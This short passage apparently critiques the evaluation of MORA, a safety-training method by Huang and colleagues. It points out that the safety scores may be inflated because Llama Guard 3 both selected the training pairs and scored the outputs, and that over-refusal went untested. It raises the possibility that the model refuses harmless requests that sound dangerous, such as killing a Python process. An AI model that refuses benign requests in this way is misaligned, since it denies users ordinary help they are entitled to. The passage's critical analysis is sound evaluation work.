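The safety figures may be somewhat inflated, because the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, helped select MORA's training pairs and scored the final responses. Huang and colleagues also did not test over-refusal. MORA's high win rate on ordinary instructions makes blanket refusal unlikely, but a model could do well on those and still refuse a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.
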